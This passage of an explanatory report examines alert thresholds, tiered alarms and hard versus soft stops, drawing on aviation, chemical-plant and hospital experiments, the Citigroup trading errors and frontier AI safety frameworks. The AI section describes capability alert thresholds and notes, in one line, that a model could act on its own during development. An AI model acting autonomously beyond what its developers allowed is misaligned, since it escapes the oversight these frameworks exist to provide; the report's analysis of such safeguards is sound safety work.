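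### Kuchar's curve

Each threshold gives a rate of caught dangers and a rate of false alarms, and plotting one against the other across all thresholds produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, derives the curve from a variable decision threshold, since a radiologist can call an image abnormal on slight evidence or only on strong evidence. The Space Weather Prediction Center's *ROC (Receiver Operating Characteristic) curves* describes the version forecasters use, in which the hit rate is the share of real events with a correct forecast and the false alarm rate is the share of non-events with a wrong one. A useful forecast lies above the diagonal line on which the two rates are equal.

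The two thresholds in the last example are points on such a curve, one with a 60% hit rate and 0.1% false alarms, the other with 90% and 5%. Moving from the stricter threshold to the looser one adds 30 percentage points of hits and 4.9 points of false alarms, a ratio of about six to one. With 999 safe actions for every dangerous one and M at 50, the company needs a ratio of about twenty to one to break even, so the stricter threshold is the better of the two. Changing the threshold only moves the company along the curve. To get more hits with the same false alarms, it needs better evidence, such as a record of which suppliers have been paid before.

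An experiment by Wickens and Colcombe shows what moving along the curve does to the people who receive the alerts. Student pilots kept a cursor on target, a stand-in for flying, while an imperfect alert helped them watch for aircraft on a collision course. The researchers used a neutral threshold in one experiment and a lower one in another:

| Threshold | Conflicts caught by the alert | False alarm rate | False alarms per miss |
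|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 36 of 46 (78%) | 29% | 1 |
| Lower | 42 of 46 (91%) | 47% | 4 |

Pilots complied less with the alerts when the threshold was lower, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the tracking task. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that misses are harmful enough to justify some extra false alarms. The pilots may have done better because they trusted the alert to catch nearly everything and could spend less time checking the traffic display themselves.

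That conclusion may not carry over to rare dangers. More than half of the aircraft in these trials were on a conflicting course, so even at the lower threshold 72% of the alerts were correct. If one aircraft in a thousand had been in conflict, the same alert would have been correct about one time in 500, and few pilots would keep checking it carefully.

An ROC curve also leaves out time. On a dangerous day, a caution at $49,000 counts as a hit even if it leaves the manager too little time to respond. A later threshold will usually look better if it is judged only by accuracy, because the danger is more obvious by then.

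In the 1990s James Kuchar, an aerospace engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a version of the curve that accounts for how the person responds to the alert. It plots successful alerts against unnecessary ones. An alert is successful if the person's response prevents an accident, and unnecessary if no accident would have happened without it. To estimate both, an engineer can simulate many versions of the same encounter, running each version once with everyone carrying on as before and once with the person responding to the alert after a realistic delay.

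If the alert comes very early, nearly every response succeeds, but many of the alerts are unnecessary. Waiting provides stronger evidence that the danger is real, and at first it barely reduces the chance of a successful response because there is still plenty of time. Later, that chance falls steeply. The best threshold is usually shortly before that fall, though how close depends on how harmful an accident would be and how harmful a needless alert would be. The simulation also counts accidents caused by the response itself, which an ordinary ROC curve doesn't distinguish from other hits and false alarms.

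Kuchar's curve can also show that no threshold is good enough. If the chance of success has already dropped by the time most alerts are true, moving the threshold won't fix the system. A better prediction would help, as would a faster response, such as a stop button in place of a cancellation.

### Optimised alerts in ACAS X

The cost rule compares asking now with never asking. A system can usually also ask later, when it knows more but the person has less time. In another invented case, there is a 10% probability at three o'clock that the agent will overspend. With F at 1, M at 50 and a manager who would certainly catch the problem if asked now, asking costs 0.9 on average. By half past three, there is an 80% chance that the day will have proved safe and a 20% chance that the probability of overspending will have risen to 50%.

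If the manager would still catch 90% of dangers at half past three, the loss from waiting is only 0.6, so the system should wait, even though 10% is far above the 2.0% threshold. If she would catch only 70% by then, the loss is 1.6 and the system should ask at once. The right time to ask therefore depends on how fast the uncertainty shrinks compared with how fast the manager loses the ability to fix the problem.

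ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS II, makes this kind of comparison in advance for a very large number of situations. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) explains that ACAS X uses a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a situation that changes step by step, partly by chance and partly through the choices made. Designers specify how the aircraft may move and how bad each outcome would be, including the nuisance of an alert. A computer then calculates a score for every possible advisory in every situation, working backwards from the end of the encounter. In flight, the system selects the advisory with the highest score.

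In a simplified version that researchers use for horizontal manoeuvres, the choices are a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn. Each choice gets a score based on the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, both speeds, the time to closest approach and the previous advisory. The system issues an alert when a turn scores higher than "clear of conflict".

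ACAS X does not use the fixed time limits of TCAS II, so two encounters with the same time to closest approach can lead to different advisories if their geometry differs. Because it takes the previous advisory into account, designers can also penalise sudden changes of instruction, which partly serves the purpose of a reset gap. Christensen and colleagues say that TCAS II often raises false alerts that needlessly add to pilots' workload, and weighing each alert against the value of waiting is a reasonable way to reduce them.

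The approach requires storing the full set of scores, which takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers reduced one table for horizontal advisories by a factor of about 180, but it still needs more than two gigabytes, while one current flight computer has half a gigabyte of memory. Christensen and colleagues compressed simplified versions with neural networks, and their best designs reproduced at least 97% of the entries. They stored the remaining entries in a separate table, so the combined system always gives the right answer for the situations on its grid.

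"Right" here means matching the original scores. If the designers misjudged how pilots respond or how bad a needless alert is, the compressed system will reproduce the mistake. A fixed limit of 25 seconds is cruder, but a pilot can learn it and an investigator can check it against a recording with a stopwatch.

### Alerts for dangerous AI capabilities

A program can track spending or an aircraft's position continuously, but developers of advanced AI models have to run tests to find out how close their models are getting to capabilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping attackers with major cyberattacks. A model might gain one of these capabilities between tests, so the threshold has to leave enough margin to cover the time between tests as well as the time to respond.

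Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) calls these limits critical capability levels. The company sets an alert threshold below each one to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. It does this assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions whose capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for safety. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company examines how close it is to the critical level and writes a response plan, which usually includes stronger safeguards.

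Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. Each tracked level is a limit in its own right, defined by the severity of the harm, and has its own safeguards. An alert threshold, by contrast, indicates that a critical level may be near.

The method from the start of this section works here if the time between tests is added to the time needed to respond. Suppose a test has a 100-point scale, the critical level is 80, and capabilities rise by at most 3 points a month. The company tests every four months and needs two months to put safeguards in place. The alert threshold is then 80 − 3 × (4 + 2), or 62. A model that scores just under 62 on one test could score just under 74 on the next, which leaves barely enough time for the safeguards. If progress speeds up to 5 points a month, the company has to lower the threshold to 50 or test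 more often.

Google DeepMind's framework allows both remedies if progress makes the margin inadequate. It gives no figure for the margin, though it describes alert thresholds as only "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a government-led AI project, calls instead for a significant buffer between capabilities that developers must report and those that would trigger a pause. A small margin can be enough if tests are frequent and the safeguards are ready, but it probably isn't if the safeguards don't exist yet.

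Google DeepMind can also move a threshold closer to the critical level if it judges that a model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable. This can sensibly correct an alert that came too early, but the company that decides whether the alert was premature also benefits from releasing the model. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the continued reliance on internal judgement.

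Google DeepMind's cyber alert went out well before the company expressed doubt about the critical level. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the first models to reach the alert threshold, and Gemini 3 Pro was still above it in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the first version of a cybersecurity test but completed none of the 13 in a newer version from start to finish. The company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level and kept its safeguards in place. It reached the same conclusion about Gemini 3.1 Pro in a model card archived by ConductAtlas.

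That changed with Gemini 4 Argon. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's October 2026 safety report, in which the company could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the critical level for cyberattacks. The alert therefore gave at least eleven months' notice. It must have become less useful over that time, because an alert that stays on from one model to the next no longer indicates how much margin is left. The older test was little help either, since a model that has solved 11 of 12 challenges can show almost no further progress on it.

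Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At first the company could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, but further analysis convinced it otherwise. A later model, Gemini 3 Pro, did not reach the alert threshold under a revised framework that the company considered better matched to real-world harm. The revision may well have been an improvement, but an alert that clears because its definition changed is not evidence that the danger has receded. With Argon, the company could not rule out an approach to the critical level for biological information.

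Events moved much faster with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. On September 1, after more tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security holes and work out how to attack many well-defended systems through them, without a person directing every step. OpenAI released the model on September 3.

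A "cannot rule out" alert is about the state of the evidence, so it can be issued before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. This makes sense when a miss would be far worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 5,000 times as bad, minimizing expected harm means acting at a probability of only 0.02%. The alert needs a probability threshold like this because a cautious enough assessor can hardly ever rule anything out completely.

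The decision window was longer than the 25 days between the two announcements, since Astra may have had the capability before OpenAI's tests detected it. The danger also begins before release, because a model can be stolen or act on its own during development. The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) therefore requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached the Critical level or that OpenAI expects to reach it. It also calls for halting further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI said that strengthening its safeguards had become more urgent and was still under way. An earlier alert would have let it do more of that work before the model became so capable.

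The safeguards also need thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for cyber misuse or unauthorised behaviour, even in work unrelated to security. Users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex may be able to review the flagged action, but in software that uses Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops.

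## Do several tiers lead to better decisions than one alarm?

Several tiers sometimes lead to better decisions than one alarm, but a stricter single alarm can work better than tiers. In laboratory experiments, tiers have helped people ignore false alerts more reliably than they have helped them catch real dangers. Tiers seem to help most when a single alarm would usually be wrong and the upper tier is usually right. In cockpit experiments where the single alarm was right about three times in four, tiers had no general benefit and slowed some responses.

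### Grading alerts by likelihood

Most of these experiments grade alerts by likelihood, not urgency. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed such alerts in 1988. In their experiment, people kept a marker on target while doing a second task, for which an automated monitor indicated how likely it was that something needed their attention. According to Wickens and Colcombe's summary, graded alerts improved performance on the second task when tracking was difficult and did not affect tracking. Only four people took part, so the experiment suggests the idea was worth testing but is weaker evidence that it works.

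In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, Bustamante and Bliss (2005) tested whether several tiers lead to better decisions than one alarm, using alarms that were mostly false. Thirty students did a tracking task and managed a simulated fuel system on one screen. A second screen, at a right angle to the first, gave alarms about two engines. To check an alarm, a student had to turn away from the main tasks and press a key to see the oil temperature and pressure.

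Each student did one half-hour session with a single alarm and one with two tiers. Each session had 100 alerts, 18 of them true. In the two-tier session, 14 of the 16 upper-tier alerts were true, compared with 4 of the 84 lower-tier alerts.

| Alerts the students looked into | Single alarm | Two tiers |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts (18) | 56% | 80% |
| False alerts (82) | 54% | 27% |
| All alerts (100) | 54% | 37% |

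With the single alarm, the students looked into true and false alerts at nearly the same rate because they could not tell them apart in advance. With two tiers, they looked into fewer alerts but found about 14 real problems instead of 10. This increase was larger when the other tasks were harder.

The scoring makes the single-alarm result more worrying. Students lost three points for ignoring a true alarm but only one for looking into a false alarm, and they could regain that point by correctly cancelling it. On the engine task alone, a student who looked into every alarm and then decided correctly would have earned about twice as many points as one who ignored them all. The students still ignored nearly half of the true alarms, probably because looking took time from their other work. However, Bustamante and Bliss report only how often students looked, not how often they then made the right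 decision.

### One, two and three tiers in a simulated plant

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared a single alarm with two and three tiers of alert. In the experiment, 44 master's students ran a simulated chemical plant. One task was to order chemicals, which meant subtracting one three-digit number from another within 15 seconds. The other was quality control, in which an automatic detector checked about six containers a minute. When it gave an alert, the student had five seconds to decide whether to click a repair button. The students could not inspect the container, so they had to decide from the alert alone.

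Students earned 1.5 points for each correct order and lost two points for each wrong decision about a container, whether they repaired a good one or let a faulty one through. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty.

Each student used one of the three systems. All three had equally sensitive detectors and the same lowest threshold, so each gave 68 alerts per 100 containers. They differed only in how they divided those alerts. (In the paper, the lower tiers are "warnings" and the top tier is an "alarm", but in aviation a warning is the top tier.) Before the main test, the students practised on 100 containers and heard a sound after each mistake. The researchers then told them how often each kind of alert was true.

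| System | Tier | Alerts | Predictive value | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single alarm | – | 68 | 43% | 38 (56%) |
| Two tiers | Upper | 16 | 88% | 16 (100%) |
| | Lower | 52 | 29% | 12 (23%) |
| Three tiers | Upper | 16 | 88% | 16 (100%) |
| | Middle | 18 | 50% | 12 (67%) |
| | Lower | 34 | 18% | 1 (3%) |

The students made the most wrong decisions with the single alarm, fewer with two tiers and the fewest with three, and each difference was statistically significant. The improvement came mainly from fewer needless repairs. Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of correct orders or in missed faults, which in a real plant would usually be more dangerous than needless repairs.

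The table allows a rough estimate of both kinds of mistake, because students who act on only some of the alerts within a tier can only be guessing which ones are true. On that basis, needless repairs fall from about 22 with the single alarm to 9 with three tiers, and missed faults fall from about 14 to 10. A drop of four missed faults would matter if it were real, but with about fifteen students per group, the experiment could easily have failed to distinguish it from chance. Even if the drop were real, students with three tiers would have missed a third of the faults.

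Wiczorek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with nearly the same set-up that found the same pattern of responses. People acted on about 70% of the alerts from a single alarm. With two tiers, they acted on 99% of upper-tier alerts and 31% of lower-tier ones.

### Matching responses to predictive value

People who cannot check alerts often act on them about as frequently as the alerts are true, which psychologists call probability matching. This is a poor strategy if acting on a false alert is as bad as ignoring a true one. If 70% of alerts are true, someone who always acts is right 70% of the time. Someone who acts on a random 70% of them is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), because most of the alerts they ignore are true.

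People tend to stop matching once alerts are credible enough. In another experiment from the Berlin laboratory where Manzey worked, 8% of people acted on nearly every alert when half the alerts were true, and 90% did when nine in ten were true. Ignoring nearly all alerts became much more common when fewer than about 40% were true.

This largely explains the results from the simulated plant. The single alarm was true 43% of the time, which is low enough for people to ignore many alerts but not all of them. When an upper tier is true 88% of the time, nearly everyone acts on every alert in it. With two tiers, however, about 15 of the 29 true alerts were in the lower tier, where the students acted on fewer than one alert in four. They caught all the faults flagged in the upper tier but missed most of the others, so total misses changed little.

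A third tier helped by moving some of those alerts into a middle group that the students took more seriously. A fourth or fifth may not help as much. In 1991, Shurtleff had people identify shapes as friends or foes with a single alarm or with systems of four, six or eight levels. People did better with four or eight levels than with the single alarm, but results for the three multi-level systems didn't differ significantly from one another.

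### A single alarm with a stricter threshold

Wiczorek and colleagues noticed that their students used the three tiers more or less as one alarm. The students acted on most upper and middle alerts and treated the lowest tier much like the green light that meant a container was fine. The benefit might therefore have come from ignoring weak alerts rather than from having several tiers, in which case a single alarm with a stricter threshold should do just as well.

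The laboratory tested this with 60 students and a nearly identical simulation. It compared the original lenient alarm, two tiers, three tiers, and a strict alarm whose threshold was at the bottom of the middle tier. About 69% of the strict alarm's alerts were true, against 43% for the lenient one.

The strict alarm did best. With it, the students and the alerting system together missed significantly fewer faults than with any of the other three, and were better at telling faulty containers from good ones. They also made the fewest needless repairs, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Three tiers were significantly better than the lenient alarm for telling faulty containers from good ones, but two tiers were not, which weakens the earlier finding in their favour. The number of correct orders was again about the same in every group.

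It may seem strange that an alarm that misses more faults by itself should lead to fewer misses overall. The reason is that a repair requires both an alert and a person who acts on it:

share of faults repaired = share that trigger an alert × share of those alerts acted on

The numbers from the 2014 experiment illustrate the trade-off reasonably well. The strict alarm's response rate comes from the follow-up. There, all users of that alarm had the same numbers of misses and needless repairs, as would happen if everyone acted on every alert and on nothing else.

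| Single alarm | Faults that trigger an alert | Share acted on | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 29 of 30 | 56% | About 16 |
| Strict | About 23 of 30 | 100% | About 23 |

People using the lenient alarm would have had to act on about four-fifths of its alerts to catch as many faults as they did with the strict one. They would then have made about 31 needless repairs, compared with 11 with the strict alarm.

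The three-tier system contained all the information in the strict alarm, so a student could have matched the strict alarm by acting on every upper and middle alert and ignoring the rest. In the follow-up, about half of the three-tier group did act on nearly all the middle alerts, but the others didn't and so missed some faults. Students with the strict alarm didn't have to decide whether to act on middle alerts, a decision that many in the three-tier group made badly.

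A serious objection to the strict alarm is that it stays silent for about 7 of the 30 faults, so nobody gets a chance to catch them. A company that chose this threshold might find it hard to defend after an accident, even if people had previously ignored many of the lenient alarm's true alerts. Three tiers are a possible compromise, since they keep the weak alerts available to anyone who wants to look at them. The objection is weaker where a danger develops gradually. If a patient's condition is getting worse over several hours, a stricter threshold may only delay the alert, which matters less if enough time remains to treat the patient.

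### Cockpit experiments that found no benefit

Wickens and Colcombe's experiments with student pilots compared single alarms with graded ones, as well as the thresholds discussed in the previous section. The single alarm said "conflict, conflict" or turned the border of the traffic display red. The graded version added a middle level, "traffic, traffic" or an amber border, for aircraft that would pass about three miles away, the boundary for a conflict.

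In general, the middle level didn't help pilots divide their attention, although Wickens and Colcombe had expected it to. At the neutral threshold, pilots tracked about 7% less accurately with graded alerts and were no better at detecting conflicts. At the lower threshold, graded alerts made conflict detection less accurate when tracking was difficult.

The reason may lie in how the graded system divided its alerts. These are the predictive values that follow from the reported counts:

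| Threshold | Single alarm | Graded: upper level | Graded: middle level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 78% (46 alerts) | 81% (37 alerts) | 48% (21 alerts) |
| Lower | 72% (58 alerts) | 71% (42 alerts) | 50% (20 alerts) |

In the cockpit, the upper tier was hardly more credible than the single alarm, which was already fairly credible, but in the simulated plant the upper tier was twice as likely to be true as the single alarm. The cockpit's graded system also gave more alerts in total, and its middle tier was right only about half the time, so the pilots got extra interruptions and little extra information about which alerts to trust. The experiments did not test this reinterpretation, but it fits the pattern that tiers help when they separate true alerts from false ones.

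*Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into a Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006) reports these two experiments and two more, each with twelve pilots. The additional experiments replaced tracking with mental arithmetic. Pilots got current and desired values for heading, altitude and airspeed, and had to work out the differences. With graded alerts, they took more than a second longer to respond to conflicts (8.5 seconds against 7.4 when they heard the values, and 8.4 against 7.1 when they read them on a screen).

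A slower response might be worthwhile if pilots used the time to finish what they were doing. Colcombe checked this by comparing middle-level alerts with single alarms for identical conflicts. When pilots heard the numbers for their arithmetic task, they took 10.9 seconds to respond to the middle level and 7.4 seconds to the single alarm, but their arithmetic was no better and may have been slightly worse. The one clear advantage of graded alerts in this experiment was that pilots detected conflicts more accurately with them when the alerts were spoken.

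### What changes when people can check

Colcombe suggests that graded alerts may be of little use when people have plenty of opportunity to see the underlying information, and could be much more valuable when they don't. The pilots in her study could see the other aircraft on a screen and judge a conflict for themselves, so the alert's confidence level mattered less.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the students in Bustamante and Bliss's experiment could also check an alarm, and tiers helped them considerably. The difference may be how much effort checking took. A pilot in Colcombe's experiments only had to glance at the corner of the screen, while a student had to leave the main tasks and call up the engine data. When checking takes effort, people have to choose which alerts to check, and a tier can help them do that.

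The earlier plant experiment that Wiczorek and colleagues describe supports this. Half of its 60 participants could open a picture that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. Among them, those with a single alarm checked 92% of alerts before deciding. Those with two tiers checked 92% of lower-tier alerts but only 37% of upper-tier ones, and immediately repaired most of the upper-tier containers they didn't check. The two groups made about the same number of wrong decisions, far fewer than participants who couldn't check, but the group with two tiers completed more orders, probably because it spent less time checking.

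Tiers can be useful even if they don't improve decisions about the alerts themselves. If a quick look is enough to judge an alert, the main benefit of tiers may be the time they save for other work. That benefit requires the upper tier to be nearly always right, because people who trust it will check its alerts less.

### Drug-interaction alerts in two hospitals

Evidence from workplaces is harder to interpret. In 2009, Paterno and colleagues compared prescribers' responses to drug-interaction alerts at two academic hospitals, using about 71,000 alerts recorded over a year. Both hospitals used the same service to detect interactions, but only one displayed the alerts in tiers by severity.

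Prescribers accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the other. The most severe alerts at the first hospital were hard stops, which prescribers could not override. The 100% rate therefore reflects the block and is almost no evidence of whether prescribers found a top-tier alert more convincing.

The alerts for moderately severe interactions are a better test, because prescribers could override them. Prescribers accepted 29% of these alerts at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the other. This is consistent with people paying more attention when an alert's appearance reflects its importance. But the study did not assign the tiers at random, and the hospitals also had different staff, patients and prescribing software, any of which could explain part of the gap.

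Accepting an alert is also not always the right decision, since a doctor may have an excellent reason to combine two drugs and monitor the patient closely. To tell how many of the additional acceptances were improvements, we would need to know which prescriptions would have caused harm. In the plant experiments, the researchers could count mistakes because they knew which containers were faulty.

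### From students to rare dangers

The participants in the laboratory experiments were mostly students, and the pilots in Colcombe's had about 100 hours of flying experience. Experienced operators may notice things that an alert leaves out, or recognise when it is usually wrong, which would reduce the benefit of tiers. But the students in the plant experiments got feedback on every mistake during practice, and then exact figures for how often each tier was right. Few operators have that advantage, and someone whose alerts are rarely followed up might take months to discover that the upper tier deserves more trust, or never discover it. The sessions were also too short to show the loss of attention that can develop over months of false alarms.

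The 30% base rate is a bigger problem. Researchers need frequent faults to get enough data from a short session, but serious dangers in real systems are usually much rarer. Suppose that only one container in a thousand is faulty and the detector is exactly as good as in the plant experiment, with the same thresholds:

| Alert | True when 30% are faulty | True when 0.1% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient single alarm | 43% | About 1 in 570 |
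| Strict single alarm | 69% | About 1 in 200 |
| Upper tier | 88% | About 1 in 60 |

People acted on every upper-tier alert when 88% were true, but there is no reason to expect them to do so when only one in sixty is true. The strict alarm would also lose its advantage, which depended on people acting every time. Keeping 69% of its alerts true at this base rate would require a threshold so high that the detector would catch fewer than one fault in a thousand. This estimate uses the experimenters' own model of the detector, in which the readings for good and faulty containers form two overlapping bell curves. For rare dangers, a credible alarm requires much better evidence, which no arrangement of tiers can replace.

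Bustamante and Bliss's experiment is a little closer to such conditions, because only 18% of its alerts were true. Tiers worked well there, but the detector was much better than the plant's. A problem also still occurred every 100 seconds on average, often enough to remind people why the alerts exist.

The comparison also depends on how serious a miss is. In the plant, a missed fault counted the same as a needless repair, so it was sensible to ignore alerts that were true 18% of the time. If a miss were fifty times as bad, it would be right to act on every one of those alerts, and a lenient alarm that people always obeyed would give the best result. If each needless repair scores 1 penalty point and each miss 50, the lenient alarm would total about 89 points per 100 containers with perfect obedience, and the strict alarm about 360. At the students' actual response rate, the lenient alarm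 would total about 710.

Higher stakes would probably make people respond more often, but not necessarily every time. The students in the engine task ignored 44% of true alarms even though a miss carried a larger penalty than a needless check. The strict alarm is therefore better than the lenient one only as long as people keep ignoring alerts, and an easy way to check the weak alerts could reverse the result.

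## When should the top tier block instead of warn?

The top tier should block when an action is almost certainly wrong and hard to undo, when waiting does little harm, and when the person can quickly reach someone with the authority to make an exception. A block prevents the action even when the person would have ignored a warning. But it also stops people who have a good reason to go ahead, and in a hospital that can delay urgent treatment.

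### Between a soft stop and a hard stop

The person who receives an alert can override a soft stop but not a hard stop. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) counts blocks that a third party can lift as hard stops. Under that definition, requiring a second person's approval is a hard stop for the first person.

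The mildest way to strengthen a soft stop is to require a typed reason. This slows the person down and leaves a record, but the same person still makes the decision and can type anything. The requirement becomes much stricter if the system accepts only certain reasons. Like a free-text reason, a password adds effort but doesn't bring in anyone else's judgement. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, studied password overrides at a Japanese university hospital.

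A second person may notice what the first one missed, provided that they examine the case themselves rather than trust their colleague. Citigroup introduced this safeguard in London after a trading error in May 2018, requiring a senior desk head to approve in advance any order without a price limit. Its staff had meant to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, but only an order to buy 2 million went through. Because the order had no price limit, it pushed the price up, and the bank lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

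A delay, such as the one-day hold on payments to new suppliers suggested earlier, gives people time to find a mistake before the action takes effect. It differs from a veto only in that the system doesn't have to ask anyone to object. But the delay helps only if something draws attention to the mistake during it.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The order form had one field for the value of the shares and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the second field, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

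Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains why the trader didn't notice the mistake. The field the trader used to check the basket's value normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. That morning the price feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

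At 8:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 alerts, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft alerts, mostly about individual shares. The basket had also exceeded a soft limit of $100 million on its total value, but because of the missing price the message showed only that the total could not be found. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and overrode the soft warnings without scrolling through the list.

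The hard blocks applied to each stock separately. They stopped any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares and let the rest of the basket continue. A final confirmation box then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks stopped | 58 | $248bn |
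| The trading system rejected | 7 | $7bn |
| The trading algorithm received | 284 | $189bn |
| Later controls suspended | 242 | $163bn |
| The market bought before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

A broad index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The loss could have been much larger, but the algorithm was splitting the orders into small pieces to sell over the whole day, which limited the damage while other controls suspended most of the orders. The trader noticed the mistake at 9:07, when a risk display showed a large and growing short position, and cancelled the order three and a half minutes later. A ten-minute delay before the first sale might not have helped, because the trader noticed the mistake from the position that the sales created.

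Monitoring staff did not stop the order either. The team that normally watched such trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. A second team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed about the incident 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

The London desk had no hard block on a basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and in 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The FCA concludes that such a block in London would have stopped the entire order. It would not have stopped the intended order, which was about one seventieth of that limit. Citigroup added the block in London eleven days after the error.

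It also lowered the limit for each share from $2 billion to $250 million, but that alone would not have been enough. The 291 orders that passed the hard blocks averaged about $670 million. The lower limit would have stopped at least $120 billion more, but as much as $73 billion could still have gone through in smaller orders. The purchasing agent's block applies to the whole day's spending because a limit on each item can miss a dangerous total.

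A better soft stop might also have prevented the error. One line with the correct total would have been far easier to notice than 711 alerts about individual shares. The confirmation box did show a total more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the error still went through, which is evidence against relying on a soft stop. But the trader had already checked the value once and dismissed a long list of alerts, so the box was a poor test of a well-designed soft stop. A stronger argument for the block than this trader's behaviour is that a $4 billion limit would have interfered very little with ordinary orders.

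### A drug alert that delayed treatment

In medicine, an order that looks dangerous may be what a patient needs. *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) reports a randomised trial of a block on prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The combination makes bleeding much more likely.

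The trial began in August 2006 at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, mostly resident physicians, to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, as was already the practice. In the other group, the computer refused the order. The alert called the combination "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic (Strom and Schinnar, *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, 2011).

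Clinicians could get past the block by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. This typed reason was the strict kind, valid only for a specific exception. Clinicians used it for only seven alerts, so they don't seem to have treated it as a convenient way around the block.

In the study, success meant that the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the group with the block, and after 13.5% of the 148 orders in the control group that would have triggered an alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, though the two groups still differed at the end.

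But the block also delayed treatment for four patients:

- one got the antibiotic three days late;
- one, who was critically ill, did not get the antibiotic as a preventive treatment;
- two got warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days.

In the patients' records, the researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The university's ethics board nevertheless judged the delays serious enough to end the trial about six months into a planned seven. At first, the board had instead questioned whether the trial was ethical because it was so sure the block would work that it worried about withholding it from the control group.

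The alerts in the group with the block concerned 52 patients, so about one in thirteen had a delay. We would also need to know how many cases of bleeding the block prevented to decide whether it did more good than harm, but the trial measured prescribing. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that the balance is unclear. The alert's wording may also have contributed to the delays. Clinicians whose patients urgently needed the antibiotic saw an instruction to call the pharmacy, but those who wanted to prescribe warfarin saw only an instruction to discontinue the antibiotic first.

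The computer could detect with near certainty that a patient was about to get both drugs, but it could not determine whether that was a mistake. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, went back to calls from a pharmacist, who can ask why the patient needs both drugs. About 300 patients a year still received both, sometimes for good reason.

The delays don't discredit prescribing alerts in general. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing, and it mentions this trial as an exception because of the delays. Strom, quoted in HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, still thought hard stops were appropriate where there is no alternative. His example was prescribing isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

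### Circuit breakers on the stock market

The circuit breakers on US stock exchanges halt trading for everyone at once, and no trader can override them. Their three thresholds are based on how far the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen since the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
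| 13% | The same again |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day, whatever the time |

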